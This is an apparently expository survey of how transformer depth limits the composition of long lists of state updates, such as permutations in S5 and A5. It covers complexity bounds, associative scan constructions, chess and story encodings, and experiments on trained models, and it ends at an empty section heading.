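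The proof doesn't rule out another way of encoding formulas in a solvable group. For S3 and A4, Barrington reports a proof that even the AND of n bits needs lists of more than polynomial length. No such proof exists for S4, the group of orderings of four objects, and he says it could "conceivably" simulate NC1 in some other way. If it did, TC0 would equal NC1, because constant-depth threshold circuits can solve the S4 word problem.

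### Chess, and the effect of notation

Merrill and colleagues show that following a chess game can be as hard as composing rearrangements of five objects. In their version of the task, the input is a board and a list of moves, each written as a source square and a target square, and the output is the final board. They represent the five objects with a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8.

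Any rearrangement can be built from swaps, so it is enough to translate each swap into chess moves. To exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays

a8 to a7, c8 to c6, a7 to c7, c6 to a6, c7 to c8, a6 to a8.

Between these moves, White shuttles one piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Black's moves all run along a row or a column, so a rook or a queen can make them, and the same moves work whichever pieces are on the two squares. After the whole list, the rook is back on a8 exactly when the rearrangements return the first object to the first position.

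The translation replaces each rearrangement with a fixed sequence of moves, so it needs only a lookup table. Chess tracking in this notation is therefore NC1-complete. The starting board can arise in an ordinary game and every move is legal, though the task ignores the rule that allows a draw when a position repeats.

The result depends on how the moves are written. "a8 to a7" doesn't identify the piece, so a reader has to know what is on a8. Standard chess notation includes a letter for the kind of piece, such as R for a rook or Q for a queen. In the construction above, a reader could then find the rook's square from the last move marked R alone. Merrill and colleagues say only that standard notation may make the task easier.

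They make the same point about stories. In their example, "Alice and Carl trade coins", the coins aren't specified, so tracking a long series of such trades is NC1-complete. They note that the format of a well-known test by Kim and Schuster (2023), in which a language model must report what each of several boxes contains, is not NC1-complete, because each sentence that moves an object names both the object and the box it goes into. To locate an object, a model only has to find the last sentence that mentions it, which AND and OR gates can do in constant depth. Two texts that describe the same events can therefore differ in difficulty, depending on whether each sentence states a result or describes a change to the previous state.

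### How often must a shallow model fail?

NC1-completeness concerns the worst case. If TC0 and NC1 differ, every fixed-depth model gets some lists of updates wrong, but those lists could be so rare that they never come up in practice. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies how accurate a shallow model can be on average. It defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any threshold circuit of depth at most d and size at most n^s, possibly using random bits, can reach on random inputs of length n. Both d and s have to be fixed first, because at any single length a large enough circuit could store every answer. Since constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate a fixed-depth transformer, the ceiling for some d and s also limits the transformer's accuracy.

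The paper distinguishes three degrees of difficulty. A task is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits gets every input right. It is average-case serial if, for long enough inputs, every such family fails on at least some fixed fraction of them. It is maximally serial if any advantage shallow circuits have over guessing shrinks faster than any power of 1/n.

| Updates | Rate for guessing | Ceiling on long lists | Degree |
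|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 1/60 | 1 | none |
| A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | 1 | none |
| A5, nearly always with at most three active updates | varies | at least 1 − 2^(−n) | inherently serial |
| S5, all updates equally likely | 1/120 | about 1/60 | average-case serial |
| A5, all updates equally likely | 1/60 | about 1/60 | maximally serial |

The ceilings of 1 for the two solvable groups are proved for any distribution of inputs. The upper limits for S5 and A5, and the claim that A5 with few active updates is inherently serial, rest on the assumption that every family of constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits gets at least one A5 list wrong at every sufficiently large length. This assumption is slightly stronger than the usual conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, which implies only that each family fails at infinitely many lengths. Under the usual conjecture, the limits would hold at infinitely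 many lengths.

It may seem odd that failing on one list should imply failing on nearly all of them. The argument, which builds on work by Miles and Viola in 2013, disguises any given list as a random one. For a list g_1 ... g_n, we pick random elements h_0 to h_n of A5 and replace each update g_i with

h_(i-1)^(-1) g_i h_i.

When we multiply the new updates, each h between two neighbours cancels against its inverse, so the product is h_0^(-1) (g_1 ... g_n) h_n. The new list is equally likely to be any list of length n, and we can recover the original product from the new one by removing h_0 and h_n. If a shallow circuit did better than guessing on random lists, a larger one could run it in parallel on polynomially many randomized copies of the same list and combine the answers.

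Taking the most common answer might not work, because the circuit could make one particular mistake more often than it gives the right answer. But the disguise also makes the pattern of mistakes the same for every list, so the larger circuit can store that pattern and choose the product that best fits the answers it received. In A5, two different products could fit equally well only if all 60 possible errors, including no error, were almost equally likely. The original circuit would then have been right only about as often as a random guess. The larger circuit would therefore solve every A5 list, which contradicts the assumption.

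This last step fails for S5, because a circuit can double its accuracy from 1/120 to 1/60, or about 1.7%, by picking any ordering with the right parity. Under the assumption, no shallow circuit can do noticeably better than that. The ordinary transformer that Zhang and colleagues tested stayed near 1/120, which suggests that it wasn't using parity.

He and colleagues generalise this into the rule that if a shallow circuit can compute a feature of the answer that leaves at most m candidates, the ceiling is at least 1/m. In A4 × Z5, counting the updates gives the part of the product that doesn't depend on their order. This leaves four candidates, and guessing among them gives an accuracy of 1/4. The ceiling for this group is 1, but the small transformers they trained reached only 1/4 on lists of 128 updates.

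If a transformer has constant precision and rounds after every operation, the relevant circuits are those of AC0, and parity takes the place of A5. He and colleagues use known results about AC0 to show, without relying on any conjecture, that parity is then maximally serial. On random inputs, the accuracy of any shallow circuit exceeds 1/2 by an amount that shrinks almost exponentially with n.

We can't use these ceilings to predict when a particular network will start to fail. The length at which a limit takes effect may depend on d and s, and the proofs don't give a value for it. The ceilings also depend heavily on which inputs are likely. In the third row of the table, all but a fraction 2^(−n) of the lists contain at most three updates that do anything. A shallow circuit can handle these lists by marking the active updates, counting how many come before each one, picking out the first,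 second and third, and looking up their product. It is right on nearly every input, even though composing updates in A5 is still hard in the worst case.

The same construction works for any fixed number of active updates, but not for a fixed proportion of them. Suppose each update has a one in a hundred chance of being a random element of A5 and otherwise does nothing. A list of a million updates then contains about 10,000 random elements. If a shallow circuit did well on such lists, we could use it to compose a list of 10,000 random elements by inserting do-nothing updates in suitable places. Under the assumption about A5, a shallow circuit's accuracy on these mostly idle lists is therefore also at most about 1/60.

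## How can about log n layers compose n updates?

A transformer can use fewer layers if it does not compute the states in order. Because composition is associative, it can combine neighbouring updates in parallel throughout the list, then combine the resulting blocks, and so on. Each round doubles the length of the blocks, so ten rounds cover 1,024 updates and twenty cover about a million. This method is called an associative scan.

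An example with eight updates uses the four swaps that turned A B C D E into D C E B A, followed by four more. Update a_5 exchanges positions 4 and 5, a_6 exchanges 2 and 3, a_7 exchanges 1 and 4, and a_8 exchanges 3 and 5. Position t of the transformer starts with its own update, a_t. In each round, it fetches the map held at an earlier position and composes it with its own. The earlier position is one back in round 1, two back in round 2, and four back in round 3. The table gives the first and last update in the block that each position holds.

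| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 | 5–8 |
| After round 3 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 | 1–6 | 1–7 | 1–8 |

A position that can't look back far enough already holds everything up to that point, so it keeps what it has. For the others, if P_l(t) is the map at position t after round l,

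P_l(t) = P_(l-1)(t − 2^(l-1)) P_(l-1)(t).

The second block, on the right, contains 2^(l-1) updates, so the first block ends just before the second begins, and no update is missing or counted twice. After l rounds, position t therefore holds the composition of its last 2^l updates, or of all t updates if t is less than 2^l. The scan needs ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds (log₂ n rounded up) to compose n updates.

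To follow the calculation at position 8, we can write each map as five digits that give the destinations of the objects in positions 1 to 5. For example, a_7 swaps the objects in positions 1 and 4, so we write it as 42315. To compose two maps, we use each digit of the earlier one to look up a digit in the later one.

| Round | Fetched from | Earlier block | Own block | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
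| 1 | position 7 | a_7 = 42315 | a_8 = 12543 | 42513 |
| 2 | position 6 | a_5 a_6 = 13254 | a_7 a_8 = 42513 | 45231 |
| 3 | position 4 | a_1 ... a_4 = 54213 | a_5 ... a_8 = 45231 | 13542 |

The result leaves A and D in place and moves B to position 3, C to position 5 and E to position 2. The final row is A E B D C, the same row we get by making the eight swaps one at a time.

Hillis and Steele described this scan in 1986 as a method for parallel computers, and Blelloch's 1990 report, *Prefix sums and their applications*, is the other standard reference. The scan makes more compositions than the sequential method, 17 in this example (seven, then six, then four) instead of seven. These extra compositions add no computation to a transformer, because every layer runs at every position anyway. Some recurrent layers also use a scan internally to process a training text in parallel.

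### Why the scan needs maps

After round 1, position 8 holds a_7 a_8. It can't hold s_8 yet, because no position has computed s_6. It has to store what the two swaps would do to any row, so it can apply them later to the row that a_1 to a_6 produce.

With a row of five objects, this difference is easy to miss, because there are 120 states and also 120 maps. It matters more if we follow only object A. The sequential method then has to store only A's current position, which takes about 2.3 bits. A scan has to store a destination for each of the five possible starting positions, because A's position at the start of a block isn't yet known. That takes about 7 bits per block. If the updates can be irreversible, such as "go to position 3 from wherever you are", destinations can repeat, so there are 5^5 = 3,125 possible maps and storing one takes about 12 bits.

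Composition is associative, so the scan gives the right answer for any list of deterministic updates, but the composed maps can become too large to store. Suppose a program has three variables, each holding a digit from 0 to 9. If every statement sets a variable to a constant or copies another variable, any composed map can be stored as three entries, one per variable. Each entry is either a constant or the name of the variable whose old value is copied. With statements like "if x equals 4, add 1 to y", the map may have no such short description and may have to list an outcome for each of the 1,000 states. With ten variables, that list would have ten billion entries.

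A map's formula can also stay short while the numbers in it grow too large. Applying "double x and add 1" n times turns x into 2^n x + 2^n − 1. For 1,000 updates, 2^n and 2^n − 1 have about 1,000 bits each, far more than the O(log n) bits that the theory usually allows.

Merrill and Sabharwal state in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that if b layers can apply an associative operation to two values, a transformer with about b log n layers can use it to combine n values. This rule covers multiplication of fixed-size matrices with true-or-false entries. They leave open whether a transformer of logarithmic depth can multiply even two matrices when the entries are integers or the matrix size grows with n.

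Logarithmic depth may not be enough when the world grows with the input. Evaluating a circuit one gate at a time is also a list of updates, each writing one bit, but every gate doubles the number of possible states. Circuit evaluation is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers whose depth is log n, or any fixed power of it, can't solve such problems unless NC = P. NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of those depths can solve, and most complexity theorists expect it to differ from P too.

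### One layer per round

Liu and colleagues showed how a transformer can run the scan with one layer per round. Layer l has two attention heads. One reads the map at the current position, and the other reads the map 2^(l-1) positions back. The MLP then composes the two maps.

Attention selects positions by comparing vectors, so the construction represents position t in a list of length T as a point on a circle at an angle of 180° × t/T. The second head can then look back k positions by rotating this point by 180° × k/T. This angle is the same for every t, so the layer's weights can encode the rotation. Each position's score is the cosine of its angle from the rotated point. With T = 8, neighbouring positions are 22.5° apart, so the target scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.92.

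Softmax attention would still spread its weight over several positions with these scores, so the layer first multiplies the scores by a factor that, in the proof, grows slightly faster than T². The factor has to be large because the neighbours score almost as high as the target, only 0.000005 less for 1,000 updates. The proof also adds T positions in front of the list, each holding a map that sends every state to the starting state. Positions near the beginning can then look back past a_1 without making the result wrong.

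The MLP stores each map as a list of destinations, like the five-digit codes above, and composes the fetched map f with the position's own map g. For maps on five items, it tests whether f sends i to j for each of the 25 pairs (i, j). If f does, the MLP passes on the jth entry of g as the ith entry of the composition. This takes about 100 neurons in the first hidden layer, whereas a lookup table for every pair of the 120 rearrangements would have 14,400 rows. Each position needs 12 numbers: five for each of the two maps and two for the point on the circle.

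These sizes don't depend on the length of the list, whereas Liu and colleagues' one-layer method for parity would use 8,000 neurons for 1,000 updates. The scan needs more layers but a much smaller MLP. It also works for every world with finitely many states, whether or not its group is solvable. If the group is solvable, the constant-depth shortcuts need fewer layers once the list is long enough.

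### A construction that keeps the residual stream

Merrill and Sabharwal object that this construction differs from a standard transformer in two ways. Its weights depend on the length of the list, so each length needs a different network. It also removes the residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input. With those connections, an old map would stay in the stream after a layer wrote a new one, and it would interfere with later rounds unless the network erased it by adding its negative.

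Their own construction keeps the residual connections and computes only the final product, at a marker token placed after the last update. At first, every position that holds an update is active. In each round, every second active position composes its block with that of the active position before it, and the others become inactive. When the number of blocks is odd, the last one has no partner, so the marker collects it.

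For 13 updates, a_13 has no partner in round 1, so the marker stores it. The other 12 updates form six blocks of two, which pair up in round 2 into three blocks of four. The last of these, a_9 ... a_12, has no partner in round 3, so the marker composes it with a_13. The other two form a_1 ... a_8, which the marker places in front of a_9 ... a_13 in round 4. The lengths of the three collected blocks, 8, 4 and 1, are the powers of two that add up to 13.

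Each round takes four layers, because the network has to find the previous active position, fetch its block, write the composition and clear the old values. With a few layers for the final steps, the total is

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5.

In this version, each layer has its own weights, so its round number can be built in. Merrill and Sabharwal also give a looped version, which repeats the same eight layers in every round and ends with nine more, for a total of 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 layers. A repeated layer can't have a round number built in, so each position has to count the active positions up to its own and check whether the count is even. This uses a general method for dividing whole numbers, which takes seven layers. The advantage of looping is that one fixed set of weights works for lists of every length, as long as the number of repetitions grows with log n.

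The proof still idealises the transformer by using average-hard attention and by allowing each layer to normalise selected parts of the residual stream before reading them.

### How many updates fit into 32 layers?

We can also use these formulas to find a length that a given depth is guaranteed to handle. Merrill and Sabharwal write in their introduction that 32 layers, as in some smaller language models, are enough for length 107, but their formulas give a shorter length.

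With 32 layers, this construction can compose at most 64 updates. Six rounds handle 64 updates and take 29 layers, while 65 updates would need a seventh round, for a total of 33 layers. Solving 4 log₂ n + 5 = 32 gives log₂ n = 6.75 and n of about 107, but the network can only run whole rounds.

The paper's formal result, Corollary 1.2, gives about 54. It avoids the rounding by replacing ⌈log₂ n⌉ with 1 + log₂ n, which is never smaller. This gives the simpler condition n ≤ 2^((d−9)/4) for a transformer with d layers, and the corollary then adds 1 for the marker. The bound is valid, but it is lower than the maximum length the construction can handle. For 80 layers, the same three calculations give about 440,000, 262,144 and 220,000.

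| Method | Layers for n updates | Updates with 32 layers | Updates with 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update per layer | n − 1 | 33 | 81 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, looped | 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 | 4 | 256 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, separate weights | 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 | 64 | 262,144 |
| Liu and colleagues | ⌈log₂ n⌉ | about 4 billion | about 10^24 |

At 32 layers, the looped construction handles fewer updates than composing them one by one, and the version with separate weights handles only about twice as many updates as that. These methods differ mainly in how many layers they use per round, which matters a lot at the depths of real models. The guarantees are only lower limits, so other weights might handle longer lists with the same number of layers. The proofs also don't show that training will find the weights they describe.

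### Are log n layers necessary?

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a number of layers proportional to log n is sufficient for recognising regular languages, the yes-or-no problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve. Their theorem doesn't show that this many layers are necessary, although Mozer and colleagues write that they proved both. Merrill and Sabharwal do use the word "necessary" in their introduction, but they are describing the depth that transformers needed in their training experiments.

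Many regular languages don't need log n layers. For example, one layer can compute parity. For the hard ones, such as the word problem of A5, the argument against shallow transformers depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. If true, this conjecture rules out only constant depth, so a depth that grows like log log n, which is about 4 for a million updates, might still be enough.

Liu and colleagues mention a simple way to trade width for depth, in which each of √n layers applies √n consecutive updates. Unless the method takes advantage of how the updates combine, each layer has to distinguish every possible list of √n updates. For 100 updates from A5, which has 60 elements, each of the ten layers would need a table with 60^10 rows, or about 6 × 10^17.

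The same idea works for the scan with much smaller tables. Suppose each layer fetches k neighbouring blocks and looks up their composition in a table. For A5, every block composes to one of 60 elements, so the table has 60^k rows. Each layer makes the blocks k times as long, so n updates take log n / log k layers, rounded up.

| Blocks combined per layer | Rows in the table | Layers for 1,024 updates | Layers for 1,048,576 updates |
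|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,600 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 12,960,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | about 1.7 × 10^14 | 4 | 7 |

If the width can grow as a power of n, say n^c, the table fits as long as 60^k ≤ n^c. This allows k to be about c log n / log 60, so log k grows like log log n, and the required depth is about

log n / log log n.

As n increases, this becomes an ever smaller fraction of log n, so transformers of polynomial width don't need a depth proportional to log n. But the saving is modest at practical sizes. For 1,048,576 updates, a table with as many rows as updates allows k = 3, which reduces the depth from 20 layers to 13.

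With a fixed width, k can't grow, so this method saves only a constant factor. But log n isn't a lower bound for fixed width either, because attention can average over the whole list in one layer rather than combine only a few blocks. The constant-depth shortcuts depend on this averaging.

### Lower bounds for following a trail

Two papers do derive lower bounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, under further assumptions. Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024) represent a text as a graph in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*. Each node is the state of one entity at some time, such as the contents of box B after a move, and arrows lead to it from the earlier states that determine it. By their theorem, a transformer needs at least ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ layers if the longest path has n arrows.

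The problem resembles following a linked list, in which each item stores only the location of the next. In the first layer, a position can read only from its neighbour in the chain, because it knows no other location. The neighbour also supplies the location of the item after it, so the position can read from further along the chain in the next layer. After L layers, a position has gathered information from up to 2^L − 1 steps away.

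The theorem assumes that a layer can't connect two nodes until the network has found the link between them. This assumption fails for a plain list of swaps, because the locations of the earlier updates are fixed in advance. Position 8 can read positions 7, 6 and 5 in the same layer. With the four-block tables, five layers compose 1,024 updates, although the formula would require 11. The formula also requires ten layers to track a light switch through 1,000 flips, because the final state depends on a chain of 1,000 earlier states, but one layer can count the flips.

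In an appendix, Fagnou and colleagues acknowledge that a model could use attention to gather the whole sequence and then process it with the MLP. They consider this worthwhile only for a heavily oversized model and report not seeing it in their experiments.

Those experiments used tasks in which the locations are hidden. In one, the input has 16 blocks of eight numbers, and each block after the first lists the positions of the previous block in shuffled order. The model has to follow these references back to the first block, which takes up to 15 steps. The theorem requires four layers for 15 steps.

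| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.9% | 77.6% | 90.9% | 98.5% | 100% |

The results fit the prediction, since four layers are nearly perfect. In a second task, each text lists 1 to 31 operations that put objects into a box, remove them, or move everything from one box to another. The moves are always written as "Move the contents of Box A to Box B", without naming the objects. The theorem requires five layers for the longest chains. With five layers, the model got the contents of every box right in 97.0% of the examples, but with four it still did so in 94.3%. Short lists were overrepresented, so a model with too few layers for the longest chains could still do well.

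*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a similar task called k-hop. One hop goes from a letter to its last earlier occurrence, then to the letter right after that occurrence. In "b c a b d a", the first hop from the final "a" leads to the second "b", which follows the earlier "a". The second hop leads to "c", which follows the earlier "b".

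In the early layers, every position can compute where its first hop leads. It can then read the hop stored at that destination to get the result of two hops, and repeating this in the next layer gives the result of four. Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, each with one attention head and a fixed width, are enough for k hops. When they trained transformers with two to six layers on texts of 100 letters, each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops the model could follow. Models with four layers could follow up to 4 hops, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16, in line with the formula.

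The lookup task of Chen and colleagues doesn't allow this doubling in a decoder, because its query comes at the end of the prompt.

To show that k-hop needs this much depth, Sanford and colleagues compare transformers with a cluster of computers, each with far less memory than the input requires. In every round, a machine can do any computation on the data it holds, then exchange messages that fit in its memory. They prove that such a cluster can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to the transformer's depth. According to a well-known conjecture, a cluster needs a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell a single cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes. If the conjecture is true, a transformer needs depth proportional to log k for k-hop.

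This result assumes that k grows as a power of the text length N, up to about √N, that the width times the number of heads stays below k^(1−ε) for some fixed ε > 0, and that numbers have O(log N) bits. Under similar conditions, the conjecture implies that transformers need logarithmic depth to determine whether a graph is connected. Mozer and colleagues claim that log n layers are necessary for both regular languages and graph connectivity, so their claim has better support for graphs than for regular languages.

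The comparison with a cluster can't give a similar bound for A5, because a cluster can compose a list of updates in a few rounds. Suppose there are a million updates and each machine can hold 1,000 of them. In the first round, 1,000 machines each compose 1,000 consecutive updates. In the second, one machine composes the 1,000 results. Five rounds are enough for any n even if each machine's memory is only proportional to n^(1/5). Sanford and colleagues also prove that a transformer can simulate a cluster, so a transformer with about six layers could do the same, at a width that grows more slowly than n.

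This doesn't contradict the conjecture about TC0 and NC1, because the model of Sanford and colleagues lets the MLP compute any function, however complex. In these six layers, the MLP would have to compose n^(1/5) updates in one step, and a lookup table for that would have 60^(n^(1/5)) rows, which grows faster than any power of n. A proof that A5 needs log n layers, or even log n / log log n, would therefore have to rely on limits on what an MLP of reasonable size can compute, as well as on how much information attention can carry.

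## How many updates do trained models of a given depth compose?

The proofs for log n layers do not establish what transformers will learn in training. Researchers test this by training small transformers only on word problems and recording the longest list that models of each depth can handle.

In most of these experiments, the model reads a random list of group elements, one per token, and has to give the product so far at every position. A list of 100 updates comes with 100 correct answers, one for each length. Merrill and colleagues chose this format to make the task as easy to learn as possible. Stories and programs rarely give the full state after every event, so a language model usually has much less to learn from.

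The experiments use different scores, which makes their results hard to compare. Some measure accuracy at a single position, such as the 40th, while others count a list as correct only if every answer in it is right. The second score is never higher than the first and can be much lower. A model that got each of 40 answers right 98% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get about 45% of the lists entirely right.

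### The fewest layers for each length

Merrill and colleagues trained five kinds of network on Z60, A4 × Z5 and A5. Two were a transformer and a recurrent network. The other three were state-space models, which carry a vector h along the sequence and change it at each token by the rule

h_i = A_i h_(i-1) + B_i x_i,

where x_i is the input at position i. The three differ in the matrix A_i. In the model named S4, which has nothing to do with the group of orderings of four objects, this matrix is the same at every token. In Mamba, it depends on the token but can only rescale each number in h, without mixing them. The third model, IDS4, computes an unrestricted matrix from each token. Merrill and colleagues built it to find out whether that one change would be enough for hard state tracking.

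They trained the networks on lists of one length at a time, increasing the length each time, and always included all 3,600 lists of two elements. For each length, they looked for the smallest number of layers with which a network got more than 90% of the test lists entirely right.

The recurrent network and IDS4 needed only one layer at every length for all three groups. The transformer, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the lists from A4 × Z5 and A5 grew longer. The transformer needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba, and often more. The A5 results are what we would expect if TC0 and NC1 differ, as conjectured, although experiments on short lists cannot confirm a claim about all lengths.

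The result for A4 × Z5 is more surprising, because its word problem is in TC0, the class of problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve. Merrill and colleagues suggest that transformers may be able to express only some problems in TC0, excluding this one, or that a constant-depth solution may exist but be difficult to learn.

For transformers, the second explanation is more convincing. The construction by Liu and colleagues handles every solvable group at a depth that doesn't depend on the list's length, though its MLPs get wider. The small transformers in *Ceiling of a Task*, which reached at most 25% on this group, also seem to have had trouble learning.

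A third possibility is that a constant-depth solution needs more layers than a scan does on short lists. If it needed ten, the smallest sufficient depth would rise with length until it reached ten and then level off. An experiment limited to shorter lists would show the required depth growing for both groups.

### Depth compared with width

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal measured how long a list transformers of different depths could handle on A5. They trained transformers with 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 layers on 100 million lists, all with a width (the number of values in the residual stream at each position) of 512. In a second series, they kept the depth at 6 and used widths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. They defined each model's effective length as the last position at which at least 95% of its answers were right, and kept only the best run for each depth and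 width.

Training began with lists of two updates and doubled the length in stages. The paper gives 1,024 as the longest length, but its appendix describes a maximum of 128 in the first runs and 512 in later ones. Merrill and Sabharwal added runs with longer lists because the first 24-layer runs had reached the limit of 128.

For depth d, width w and effective length n, the best-fitting lines were

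d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 (r² = 0.93),

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7 (r² = 0.98),

where r² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. Solving the first equation for n gives the lengths in the second column.

| Layers, at width 512 | Updates | Width, at 6 layers | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 128 | 9 |
| 12 | 55 | 256 | 16 |
| 18 | 132 | 512 | 23 |
| 24 | 313 | 1,024 | 30 |

Doubling the length takes about five more layers, while doubling the width adds only about seven updates. The last row is a fair comparison because the number of weights in a transformer layer usually grows with the square of its width. A 24-layer model of width 512 therefore has about as many layer weights as a six-layer model of width 1,024, but it composes ten times as many updates. If both trends continued, composing 100 updates would take about 16 layers at width 512, or a width of about 840,000 with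 six layers.

Both fits give 23 updates for six layers and width 512, but both series include that combination, so the agreement isn't independent support for either fit.

The depth line can't hold much below the tested range, because at zero layers it still gives ten updates. Above the range, it gives about 1,000 updates for 32 layers and a million for 80, but the experiment included no models that deep. Even within the range, seven depths aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve. A curve on which length grows roughly as the square of depth could also go from 23 updates at six layers to 313 at 24, but at 12 layers it would give about 85, where the depth line gives 55. Merrill and Sabharwal don't report how well such a curve fits. Length clearly grows faster than depth in their data, but the evidence that the growth is exponential is weaker.

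The same caution applies to width, where the line is fitted to four points. Merrill and Sabharwal write that their theory predicts exponential growth in width, but their theorem implies only that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, no polynomial width is enough for lists of every length at a fixed depth.

Because only the best run at each depth was kept, the results show that at least one run reached a given length, but a typical run may fall well short of it. They don't show that a longer list needs more layers, because another run might have gone further. The number of runs also varied from three to eight per depth, and the best of eight will tend to beat the best of three, all else equal. Merrill and Sabharwal describe logarithmic depth as "necessary and sufficient" for learning these problems, but results from the best runs can only support the claim that it is sufficient.

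The results rule out the simplest account of these models, in which they compute each state from the previous one, at one update per layer. A 24-layer network that worked this way could reach only the 25th state.

The fit also helps explain why Zhang and colleagues' eight-layer transformer failed on 256 updates. On the fitted line, eight layers correspond to about 31 updates, and 256 updates require 23 layers, so too little depth would have been enough to cause the failure. The line is only a rough guide here, though, because their lists didn't come from A5.

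### Nineteen worlds with 100 updates

Liu and colleagues had already run a broader experiment in 2022, training transformers modelled on GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 tasks. These included parity, A5, S5 and several worlds with irreversible updates, and each list had 100 random updates. For every task, there was at least one depth at which the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new lists. The models saw at most a million lists in training, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so they can't have memorised the answers.

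Non-commutative groups needed deeper networks than commutative ones. For A5, a 16-layer limit roughly agrees with Merrill and Sabharwal's line, which gives 16 layers for 100 updates. The two experiments used different training and different methods of selecting the best run, so we shouldn't expect a closer match.

Training was unstable on both parity and S5. Runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with very different accuracies, and some models got worse as training continued. Liu and colleagues say they report the best of 20 runs because they wanted to test whether training could reach a solution at all.

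They also tested transformers with less information in training. In one version of the S5 task, the correct answers gave only the first entry of the current ordering, a number from 1 to 5. The transformer still reached 99.6%. In another version, the training data gave the full state only at randomly chosen positions. When these positions became rare, transformers often failed to learn lists of 100 updates. An LSTM (long short-term memory network, a widely used type of recurrent network) learned the task however rare the positions were.

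### Longer lists and unusual lists

All these accuracies are for lists like those in training. Liu and colleagues found that the same transformers did much worse on other kinds of lists, even when the rules for combining updates stayed the same.

For parity, each update in the training lists had a 50% chance of being a flip, so a list of 100 updates nearly always contains between 35 and 65 flips. If the model counts the flips and then looks up whether the count is odd, it has almost no training examples from which to learn the right answer for a count of 90. In the tests, accuracy fell as the share of flips moved away from one half. Liu and colleagues sorted the lists by number of flips and found that the errors were concentrated at counts that were rare in training. An LSTM kept perfect accuracy throughout, as we would expect from a network that only has to track whether the count so far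 is odd.

Accuracy also dropped sharply on lists longer than those in training, for parity and for a task with nested brackets. One possible cause is that the model was never trained on the vectors that mark the later positions. Liu and colleagues tested this by shifting the position numbers at random during training, so that training covered every number used in the test. Accuracy improved but remained imperfect, and removing the position information altogether had a similar effect.

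Parity needs only one layer at any length, so a lack of depth can't explain these failures. Depth isn't the obstacle for Huang and colleagues' one-layer transformer either, because it writes down each intermediate state and reads it back, so it has to apply only one update at a time. They prove that gradient descent can teach it to track states this way. How far the learned method carries over to longer lists depends on what the model tracks.

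If only one update leads from any given state to any other, as with the hand of a clock, the model learns to focus its attention sharply on the update it needs and can then handle lists much longer than those in training. This condition also holds when the state is the whole row of five objects, but not when the model follows a single object, because many rearrangements move that object between the same two positions. Huang and colleagues prove that attention is less focused in the single-object case, and that the model works only up to a fixed multiple of the training length. In their experiments, a model trained on a clock with six positions handled far longer lists than one that followed a single object under S5. They also prove that the single-object model can extend its range by training on its own written solutions, doubling the length at each stage.

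### A weaker test of S5

A more recent preprint, *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026), proposes a theory of how neural circuits in the brain handle constraints and compares a model based on that theory with transformers and an LSTM. Its S5 lists use three updates: do nothing, swap two objects, or move all five around a loop. Each network trained on 10,000 lists of 1 to 40 updates. The transformers had a width of 128, and one version applied a single layer repeatedly. The table gives the percentage of 40-update lists that each network got entirely right, averaged over five runs.

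| Network | Parity | Z5 | S3 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2 layers | 0.0 | 70.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 1.0 | 72.3 | 0.4 | 14.3 |
| One layer applied 5 times | 0.1 | 71.9 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| One layer applied 40 times | 14.8 | 73.6 | 75.0 | 68.2 |
| LSTM | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

No transformer got any S5 list of 100 or more updates entirely right. The LSTM got 99.2% right at length 100 and 85.8% at length 1,000.

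He and Wu present the S5 column as evidence that a fixed depth isn't enough, but the parity column makes this hard to accept. The six-layer transformer did better on S5, the hardest of the four tasks in theory, than on parity, which one layer can compute. Liu and colleagues had trained transformers to more than 99% accuracy on parity with lists more than twice as long. The transformers in this comparison were probably undertrained, so their failure on S5 is weak evidence about depth.

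The settings suggest several reasons. Merrill and Sabharwal used 10,000 times as many training lists, and their width fit gives only nine updates for six layers at width 128. Scoring whole lists also turns small error rates into large ones. An average of 14.3% could come from one run near 72% and four at zero. Applying the layer 40 times instead of five raised the S5 score from 14% to 68%, but it helped even more on S3, which is solvable. The scores at length 100 also depend on both depth and how well the model handles lists longer than those it trained on.

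He and Wu's own model got every list right, even at length 1,000. It records which state follows each combination of state and update, then works through the list from left to right. With 120 states and three updates there are only 360 combinations, and 10,000 training lists are more than enough to cover them. The model takes more steps for longer lists, as a recurrent network does, so its success is not evidence about what a fixed number of layers can do.

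### What weights can express and what training finds

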